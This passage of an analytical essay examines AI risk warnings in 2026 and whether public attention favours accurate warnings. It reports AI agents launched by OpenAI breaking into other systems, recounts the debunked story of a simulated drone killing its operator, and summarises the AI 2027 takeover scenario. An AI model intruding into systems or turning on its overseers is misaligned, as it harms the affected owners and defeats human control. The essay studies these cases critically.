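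Coxon had posted his thread only the evening before. A six-page letter with that many questions must have been mostly ready by then, and it relied heavily on METR's report from two weeks earlier. So the warnings probably made the inquiry seem more urgent, but METR's evidence is more likely to have prompted it.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing that Hawley's subcommittee held on 30 September. The senators invited Altman, but he declined. METR's president, Chris Painter, told them that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". He thought leading laboratories could fully automate AI research within two years. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described a more ordinary case, in which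 an attacker in Mexico used AI to try thousands of passwords on a water utility's network but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

The hearing therefore covered both extinction warnings and present-harm warnings, and the break-in was relevant to both. This is slight evidence against the distraction argument, at least for hacking. The hearing was about AI agents, so bias in hiring had no obvious place in it.

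The senators Liu quotes argued about the remedy, but none denied the danger. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems caused, and the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. Joni Ernst, a Republican, objected to slowing down: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The debate had reached the stage in Downs's cycle when people begin to weigh the sacrifices a solution would require.

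The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law. The group sought a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the case had no merit. A lawsuit does not require new legislation or 60 votes, and the tactic has worked before. Baumgartner and Jones write that the settlement that cost the American tobacco industry hundreds of billions of dollars grew largely out of legal theories from Mississippi's attorney general.

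### What the dates rule out

A warning can't cause something that happened before it, which rules out several tempting claims about 2026. It is also useful to distinguish binding responses, which compel someone to do something, from symbolic ones, which only acknowledge a problem.

| Response in 2026 | Date | Binding? | Could the break-in or Coxon's post have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's governor signs SB 315, a state AI law | 6 July | Yes | No, it came before both |
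| Two representatives introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Only if it becomes law | The break-in may have prompted it; the post came later |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose AI begin | 2 August | Yes | No, the schedule dates from 2024 |
| Hawley opens his inquiry | 9 September | Not without a subpoena | The break-in, yes; the post could only have added urgency |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sues OpenAI | 29 September | Only if the court grants an order | The break-in, yes |
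| Six companies sign the White House Accord | 29 September | No | Plausibly both |
| The Senate subcommittee holds its hearing | 30 September | No | The break-in, yes; the post perhaps helped |

Only two entries in the table were binding when they occurred, and neither could have been a response to the break-in or to Coxon. The EU's AI Act had set the August 2026 start date for European enforcement powers two years earlier, though someone who saw the wave of warnings that summer might easily have connected the two.

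Older warnings could still have influenced policy. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on those rules in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the final text mentions problems of controlling AI among the risks. ChatGPT explains the change at least as well, since it made general-purpose models familiar to European legislators. Illinois legislators, too, could have been responding to years of warnings, or copying states that had already acted.

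"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter on slowing AI development, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement of the break-in. The timing suggests that the break-in encouraged people to sign, though the organisers may have begun collecting the 1,100 names earlier. Two months later, the government's most prominent response was an agreement on a subject other than slowing AI development.

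President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and a court can't enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

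Trump had dismissed the warnings as a hoax and written in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI. He may have privately become more worried, but he had political reasons to back the accord either way. It came five weeks before an election, when most voters wanted more regulation, and it let him respond to them without passing a law or admitting that the danger was real. The companies had a reason to like it too, since a voluntary agreement can make legislation seem less necessary.

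The year's incidents and warnings together probably helped bring about the accord, which is difficult to imagine without them. Nobody can say how much Coxon, the break-in and the executives who were themselves asking for a slowdown each contributed. The accord had limited success in reassuring the public. In an October poll described by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, 67% of Americans disapproved of the way Trump was handling AI.

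### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and several of the winners had campaigned against the AI industry. The economy mattered more to most voters, and polls differ on how much AI contributed. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which less than 1% named them as the most important issue. The two results can both be right because voters can consider several issues major but name only one as the most important.

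Two funding networks made AI their main cause. Public First, which wants stricter rules and received at least $20 million from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher win rate may not reflect greater influence. Some also disagree with their backers. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future supported heavily, has called for federal guardrails and says AI could "destroy our kids", according to NDTV Profit.

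Voters also imposed binding restrictions directly, passing more than 30 local ballot measures against data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. These are probably the most concrete results of public hostility to AI in 2026, and they have little to do with extinction, because people who live near data centres worry about electricity and land. The anger also predated the year's famous warnings. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described Democrats winning in November 2025 on promises to limit AI, ten months before Coxon's post. The warnings did give candidates more to say. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own technology might cause human extinction.

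The new majority's most immediate gain is control of committees and their agendas. Altman could decline an invitation from Hawley, but a committee subpoena is much harder to refuse. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote the Democratic senator Ed Markey's prediction that technology executives will have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Passing a law will be harder, because Democrats still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

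The Cato Institute expects the debate to stall in Washington and move to the states, whose legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions. Baumgartner and Jones describe the same route for American welfare reform, which began in the states before it became national policy. State legislators can also move to Congress, as Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, did when they won seats in the House. Even if they achieve nothing there, a state law can affect the whole country, since a company may find it easier to follow one state's rules everywhere than to build a separate model for that state. The Cato Institute regards this as a danger, but it gives campaigners who have a proposal ready and no chance of 60 votes in the Senate a good reason to start with California's legislature.

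## Whether attention favours accurate warnings

Legislators who act on a famous warning may prevent a disaster if the danger is real, or waste money if it isn't. They could use fame as a guide to accuracy if accurate warnings usually attracted more attention than inaccurate ones. It is hard to find out whether this is true, partly because accuracy means something different for each kind of warning.

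### What makes a warning accurate

| Kind of warning | Example | It is accurate if |
|---|---|---|
| Report of fact | AI agents broke into a company's computers | They did |
| Dated forecast | AI will replace half of all office workers by 2030 | That happens by 2030 |
| Probability | The chance of extinction within ten years is 10% | About one in ten of the events that the speaker rates at 10% happen |
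| Conditional | AI will escape human control unless governments act | It would have escaped if they had not acted |

Investigators can check a factual report as soon as they have the evidence. A dated forecast takes longer to check, but anyone can do it once the date has passed. An undated forecast sets no date after which people can check it.

A warning that gives a probability is harder to judge. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance of happening within a decade expects it not to happen, so a decade without it hardly counts against her. Suppose a second forecaster put the chance at 1%, and we trusted both equally at first. If the disaster doesn't happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so our confidence in the second should rise from 50% to 99/(90 + 99), or about 52%. We would need many forecasts to tell which forecaster is more accurate.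 Even if a forecaster correctly gave 22 independent events a 10% chance each, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of them happened.

Extinction forecasts can never build a track record, because nobody would be left to note the one that came true. People who look back at old extinction warnings will always find that humanity survived, whether the risk was tiny or large. They can learn more from the same forecasters' predictions about smaller matters, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year.

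A conditional warning can look false because people heeded it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people decided the warning had been a false alarm, although successful repairs would have produced the same result. Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. The comparison isn't conclusive, because both countries used software that American companies had already repaired.

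Atmospheric scientists cannot observe what would have happened to the ozone layer if governments had never limited the chemicals that destroy ozone, so they simulated it. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Counting every past warning that was not followed by a disaster as false would therefore misclassify the ozone warning.

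### The pessimistic argument

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review article about psychology's view of human nature, describes newsrooms that favour drama and negativity, algorithms that often intensify the preference, and false or novel content that travels faster than the truth. Someone could build a gloomy argument about warnings from these findings:

1. Journalists and ranking algorithms select warnings by news values, and truth isn't one of them.
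2. False or exaggerated claims tend to be more novel and frightening than accurate ones, which gives them an advantage.
3. So the warnings that succeed are mostly inaccurate.

The first premise is roughly right about forecasts. A reporter can check whether a scientist said that AI might kill everyone, but she can't check whether it will. She may be able to check a factual claim, however, and a careful newspaper won't knowingly print a false one.

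On its own, though, this premise implies only that warnings are selected without regard to accuracy. If an editor chose stories at random, the proportion of accurate warnings in her newspaper would be about the same as in her inbox. Fame counts against a warning only if the features that attract attention are more common in inaccurate warnings than in accurate ones. This second premise is a factual claim that needs evidence.

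In an invented example, 30 of 100 warnings are accurate and 70 are not. The table shows how much attention each group receives, where 1 unit is the attention a typical accurate warning gets before anyone scrutinises it.

| Situation | Accurate warnings | Inaccurate warnings | Accurate share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds spread equally | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Inaccurate ones spread 1.7 times as readily | 30 | 119 | 20% |
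| Scrutiny then passes 80% of accurate and 40% of inaccurate ones | 24 | 47.6 | 34% |

In the first row, attention favours neither accurate nor inaccurate warnings, but most successful warnings are inaccurate because most warnings were inaccurate to begin with. The pessimist's conclusion could therefore be true even if attention did no harm, and a list of famous false alarms can't show that it did. We would need to know how often accurate and inaccurate warnings each succeed, including the many that nobody remembers.

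The advantage of inaccurate warnings in the second row matters, but less than the starting proportion. If 60 of the 100 warnings had been accurate, their share after the same unequal spread would be 60/(60 + 68), or 47%. In the third row, checkers pass accurate warnings twice as often as inaccurate ones, which more than offsets the unequal spread. For half of the successful warnings to be accurate, checkers would have to pass accurate warnings about four times as often as inaccurate ones.

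The sociologist Allan Mazur has come closest to counting real cases. He examined 31 warnings about technology and health that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, which comes from the organisation whose press published his book. He chose old cases because later knowledge had changed the verdict on many of them. He judged 18 valid and 13 not.

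So 58% of these well-known warnings were accurate, which is evidence against the claim that successful warnings are mostly false. The evidence is fairly weak because there are only 31 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 41% and 74%. We also don't know how many warnings from those years attracted no controversy, or how many of those were valid, so we can't tell from this count whether attention helped the accurate ones. If false warnings had an advantage of 1.7 and nobody scrutinised them, about 70% of all the warnings would have had to be valid to produce Mazur's result.

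### How false news spreads

The figure of 1.7 comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which covers every story on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that any of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. About 3 million people spread these stories in about 126,000 cascades, each an unbroken chain of retweets from a single original tweet.

False tweets were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after controlling for the original author's followers, activity, account age and verified status. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Larger followings can't explain the difference, because the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average. Automated accounts can't explain it either, because removing them left the main results unchanged.

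Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether novelty was responsible by comparing the rumours that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days. The false rumours were less like the earlier tweets than the true ones were, and they drew replies with more words of surprise and disgust. These results fit the pessimist's second premise, although the researchers say they can't claim that novelty caused the retweets.

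Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, so three students checked a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The pattern was nearly identical, which is good evidence that fact-checkers' choices did not produce it. But both sets consisted of rumours, and most accurate news never becomes a rumour that anyone needs to check.

In the same paper, a larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades, meaning that more than 1,000 people had posted the story independently. A single false tweet tends to spread further than a single true one, but a true story may still reach as many people through a greater number of short chains. An earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours found more shares per true rumour than per false one. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study inconclusive because it was smaller and missed the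 growth of false news after 2013.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the Twitter data. The original study had reported that false cascades were larger, deeper and broader than true ones. But large cascades tend to be deep and broad anyway, and when Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape disappeared. False news seems to spread by much the same process as true news, but with higher "basic infectiousness", their term for the chance that someone who receives a story passes it on.

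*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) cites this result as support for the view that people share news for the same social reasons as gossip. If so, most of them care little whether a story is true, and they want to pass on false stories for some other reason, perhaps because those stories are more striking. This interpretation is plausible, but nobody asked the people who retweeted why they did so.

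More recent work suggests that ambiguity may matter more than falsehood in making stories keep coming back. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, counted the separate peaks in popularity of 123 stories, using about 2 million tweets. Stories that fact-checkers had rated as partly true returned more often than stories that were clearly true or clearly false. Given the data, a statistical model based on ambiguity was 6.6 times as likely as one based on falsehood. Still, their best model explained less than 7% of the variation in how often stories returned.

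These findings apply better to some AI warnings than to others. A fact-checker can rate a report that a chatbot helped a criminal, but not a statement that AI might kill everyone in ten years, because the evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet. This uncertainty is different from that of a half-true rumour. If ambiguity has the same effect in both cases, we should expect extinction warnings to keep returning, and this wouldn't be evidence that they were false.

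### Negative words and exaggeration

The second premise also says that frightening claims attract more attention. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues tested something close to this in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), using records from Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait. Upworthy used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story and keep the one that drew the most clicks. The researchers analysed 12,448 of these experiments, in which Upworthy showed headlines more than 205 million times.

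Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average headline got 13,900 clicks per million showings, so one more negative word would raise that to about 14,220. An editor who publishes thousands of headlines would notice the gain, but it is too small to explain why some warnings become world news and others disappear.

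Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words of fear would increase clicks, but these words slightly reduced them. Words of sadness increased clicks. The researchers suggest that people may choose what to read in private differently from what they share in public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that negative articles are also shared more. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) found in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* that emotional wording accounted for part of the difference between true and false rumour cascades on Twitter. Some kinds of bad news therefore clearly have an advantage, but it is too simple to say that fear sells.

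Accurate accounts of serious dangers also use many negative words, so an advantage for negative wording doesn't amount to an advantage for false warnings. Upworthy's experiments compared headlines for the same story, so the extra clicks came from the wording and not from whether the story was true. The experiments support the narrower concern that editors have a reason to choose the grimmest available description of whatever they are reporting.

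Ordinary people may also exaggerate risks when they repeat warnings. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial risk along a chain and made the risk sound greater as they retold it. A warning can therefore become exaggerated without anyone lying, as happened in some retellings of Coxon's message.

### Availability cascades

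A belief can also spread because it is already widespread. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain this through the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge an event to be more likely if examples come to mind easily. Public talk about a danger supplies examples, which make the danger seem more plausible. More people then talk about it, and examples become even easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

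In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the view that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people repeat that view, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they want approval. Activists, companies and officials can try to start a cascade by drawing attention to a striking case.

In a simple model, two people's evidence is enough to start an informational cascade. People decide one after another whether a chemical is dangerous. Each has private evidence that is right two times out of three, hears what the earlier people concluded, and follows her own evidence in a tie. If the first two both say the chemical is dangerous, the third should agree even when her own evidence says it is safe, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person and everyone after her are in the same position. If the first two disagree, their conclusions cancel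 out and the third decides as if she were first.

In this model the crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five, compared with one time in three for a person judging alone. The majority of a thousand people judging independently would almost never be wrong, but the two crowds may look equally convincing from outside. Nobody in the model is foolish or dishonest, so a false alarm doesn't prove that someone behaved badly.

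Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. In 1978 stories in the local newspaper alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs, who went from door to door and organised protests. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency that August, and the state agreed to move 239 families.

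In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families the same month, and later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. Scientists eventually discredited the study. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported finding no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater.

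Kuran and Sunstein say it remains unproven that the waste at Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone, which is a weaker claim than saying it was harmless. This doesn't show that the law was a mistake, because there were other dumps, and the agency had been working on a bill before Love Canal became famous. They accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to neglected problems. Social pressure can also suppress an accurate warning, if people who know about a danger keep quiet because their colleagues do.

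Another of their examples is more doubtful. Apple growers used to spray their trees with a chemical called Alar, and in 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that it could cause cancer. The public reaction became a standard example of a false alarm, and Kuran and Sunstein count it among the costly errors. The journalist Elliott Negin argued in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* that the risk was real. The environmental writer Meadows cites Negin's count of 160 references to Alar in 80 articles published in 1995, nearly all of which repeated the false-alarm story, and blames industry-funded public relations groups for its persistence.

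The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a view between these two. Critics complained that few journalists had compared Alar with other risks or explained why estimates of its danger conflicted. But the writer Gregg Easterbrook thought society was better off without a chemical that did nothing important, even if the gain in safety was very small.

If Negin is right, the claim that Alar was a false alarm spread through its own availability cascade, in which journalists learned it from other journalists and each mention made it seem safer to repeat. Anyone counting past false alarms therefore has to investigate each one, because a warning's reputation is no more reliable for identifying false alarms than for identifying real dangers.

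### Real dangers that people play down

The pessimistic argument covers only warnings that get too much attention. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain warnings that get too little as well. They compared society to a stereo receiver that can turn a signal up or down. Scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends all act as "amplification stations" that strengthen some parts of a message about risk, weaken or drop others, and pass the result on. People's responses can then cause further harm or lead to new protection.

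The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a case of amplification. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules, devastated the plant's owner and increased opposition to nuclear power. Their examples of attenuation, the playing down of a risk, were smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon gas in houses and carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter. These risks were well documented but attracted relatively little public interest. They add that some attenuation is necessary because nobody could cope with worrying about every danger they meet in a day.

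Public concern about an event can depend more on what it seems to reveal about the future than on the damage it does. A train crash may kill many people and cause little lasting concern, because trains are familiar. A small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that nobody is in control and that worse may follow. Kasperson and colleagues call this an event's signal value. Thirty-eight years before Coxon left Anthropic, they listed the resignation of an official "in conscience" as an event with potentially high signal value, because it suggests that managers are hiding the risks.

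Unlike the pessimist's view, this theory predicts that people will focus on dangers that are new, dramatic and hard to understand, and neglect those that are familiar, gradual and scattered, whether or not the warnings are accurate. People could therefore underrate the harm from a biased hiring program even if every report about it were correct.

*Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification strongly affected the social and economic consequences but was systematically related to features of the risks themselves. Public reaction therefore carries some information about a danger, although it may reflect how strange the danger is rather than how many people it will kill.

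Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. They have a point, because the costs of Three Mile Island were real even if the radiation harmed nobody. But they couldn't say that people underestimated the dangers of smoking without relying on some estimate of the harm it does. We can accept that harm includes social consequences and still ask whether the number of deaths matched the forecast.

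### Scrutiny and false alarms

The more attention a warning gets, the more people have a reason to check it. A company accused in a warning will look for mistakes in it, and so will campaigners who want the attention for another problem. But these critics have as much reason to attack an accurate warning as an inaccurate one. Their scrutiny favours accurate warnings only if inaccurate ones are easier to refute, as false reports of fact usually are. A forecast about 2035 is hard to refute now, so critics are more likely to attack the person who made it. If 60% of accurate warnings and 60% of inaccurate ones survived scrutiny, the accurate share in the earlier example would stay at 20%.

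Good scrutiny can also come too late or be ignored. In 1980 a panel of experts reviewed the evidence on Love Canal and endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its review hardly affected what happened next. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Kasperson and colleagues think a dispute between experts may even increase fear, since it suggests that nobody understands the danger.

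People who give false alarms might lose credibility, which would discourage them from giving more. Tornado warnings are useful for testing this because forecasters issue many of them and learn within about an hour whether they were right. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. This suggests that people had learned to ignore warnings, although the data covered deaths and injuries, not how people responded to warnings.

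In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues studied people's responses directly, through four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern states. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter, and most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Survey answers are weaker evidence than deaths, since people may overstate how careful they were. But if residents don't know how often local warnings are wrong, it is unclear how the errors could have made them complacent. False alarms probably do some harm, but perhaps less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

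Warnings can be good even when they have a high rate of false alarms. If ignoring a real tornado is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary trip to the basement, people should take shelter whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1%. Forecasters who followed that rule could be wrong almost 99% of the time and still be giving good advice. The same reasoning supports taking a small chance of extinction seriously, but it also depends on the burden of the remedy, and a ban on improving AI would be a far greater burden than a few minutes in a basement.

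Tornado warnings also come from one agency, which suffers if people stop trusting it, whereas warnings about AI come from hundreds of people who don't coordinate. Someone who exaggerates may gain a large audience, while the loss of trust falls mostly on whoever gives the next warning. So even if false alarms damage credibility, this may not deter the people who raise them.

### Effectiveness and honesty

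The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the resulting temptation in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth, including doubts and qualifications, but that they also wanted to prevent a disaster. For that they needed media coverage, which meant offering frightening scenarios and simple statements, with little mention of doubt. Each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both." Critics often quoted him without that last sentence, as if he had recommended lying.

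If the chance of saving everyone justified exaggerating a risk, the people most convinced of a danger would exaggerate the most, including those who are wrong. Listeners would also lose the ability to compare risks. If everyone who believes a risk is between 5% and 50% announces 50%, nobody can tell which warnings to worry about, and a speaker who sincerely believes 50% has no way to communicate that.

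The opposite answer is to state every doubt every time. This protects trust, but it isn't possible in a 20-second interview, where any speaker has to leave out nearly everything. Caution can also make a warning inaccurate, if a scientist understates a danger in order to seem responsible. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to err "on the side of least drama", and that several of their projections had turned out too low.

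Others would have official assessments set out the evidence and campaigners argue for action. This division helps readers who look at both, but most people will hear only the campaigners, because a balanced assessment has few of the qualities that make news.

Stephen Schneider's solution was to use comparisons that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with articles and books that contained the details. One such comparison is fire insurance. Most people who buy it don't expect their house to burn down, but they still consider the money well spent. Comparisons like this let people call for action without pretending that disaster is certain.

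The dilemma may also be less severe than he feared. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues showed some participants a figure on its own and others the figure with a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while vague verbal doubt reduced it more. The figures concerned subjects such as unemployment, so the result might not hold for extinction. But it suggests that a person who believes the risk is between 5% and 20% would lose little trust by giving that range. The experiments didn't test whether a newspaper would put the range in the headline.

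## How well-known AI warnings have held up

Allan Mazur could use decades of later research to judge old controversies about technology. Warnings about AI are much more recent, but several famous ones included claims that people can already check.

A fair sample must choose warnings for the attention they attracted, whatever happened afterwards. The six below meet that rule, including a story that its own source withdrew. The comparison should also include some reassurances, because checking only warnings can't show how often people were wrongly reassured. Choosing by attention can't remove bias completely, since anyone selecting cases in late 2026 already knows most of the outcomes.

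### GPT-2 and fake text

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It listed four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing.

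OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right, though people often remember the company as claiming that the model was too dangerous to release. That stronger phrase appeared in media coverage, which The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, described as a flurry. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discusses accusations that the company wanted hype, though its author, a former OpenAI intern, had been shocked by how well the model wrote.

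Some other researchers took the danger seriously enough to withhold models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute held back the largest versions of its own similar model.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delayed release probably doesn't explain this, because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own copy of the full model in August.

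OpenAI's announcement was mostly wrong about GPT-2 itself but mostly right about where the technology was heading. Newer models have made spam and phishing messages very easy to write, and in May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none had gained much of an audience. OpenAI had written about "systems like GPT-2", so anyone scoring the warning has to decide whether that phrase includes systems released years later.

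### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* recounts his story of a simulated test in which a drone learned to prioritize destroying missile sites, but a human sometimes ordered it not to fire. In his account, the drone "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective."

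The story spread around the world in early June, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* shows how closely it matched the plot of a well-known film, *The Terminator*.

Hamilton had presented his account as fact, so the Air Force could check it immediately, and it denied ever running such a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* recounts that on 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice to its website saying Hamilton "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment.

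Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may have been right, but the original report described a test that never took place, and nothing AI agents have done since makes that report true.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people feared that deepfakes (AI-generated images or recordings that imitate real people) would decide some of them. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI's ability to manipulate voters was "a significant area of concern". In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. News coverage often reduced these worries to whether a deepfake could swing an election.

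Political deepfakes did appear. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call imitating President Biden's voice that told them to save their vote for November. Biden still won the primary, and regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million.

There is no convincing case of a deepfake changing the result of a major election that year. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and political misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the main elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

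The popular warning that deepfakes would decide elections was wrong about 2024, although a small effect in a close race remains possible because nobody can rerun an election without the fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's findings suggest that people who wanted to mislead voters already had tools that worked. The warnings may instead have prevented the harm, since technology companies promised to detect deepfakes and several US states restricted them, but that explanation is less simple.

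### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity in mid-2030. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a *Guardian* article, says that Vice President Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview, and that Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

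*AI 2027*'s five authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they included many dated figures. Eli Lifland, one of the five, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones are more useful even if a particular one is unlikely. The title was easy to misread. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates, by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. They added a note about this to the website in November 2025.

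In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in 2025. It concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. AI models reached 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue, about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

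A July note raised the estimate to "more like 75%". In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

People who grade their own forecasts can choose what to count. If the authors had weighted all 15 numerical predictions equally, the February grade would have been 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. They averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. This lowered the grade, so the choice does not appear self-serving.

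Two other choices matter more. One of AI Futures Project's 2025 graphs, showing how long a programming task AI could complete with 80% reliability, contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the corrected curve predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted. The published curve seems fairer to score, since readers saw that one. AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping programmers in early 2025, after a METR trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. It acknowledges that this revision affected the grade. It also published its spreadsheet, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

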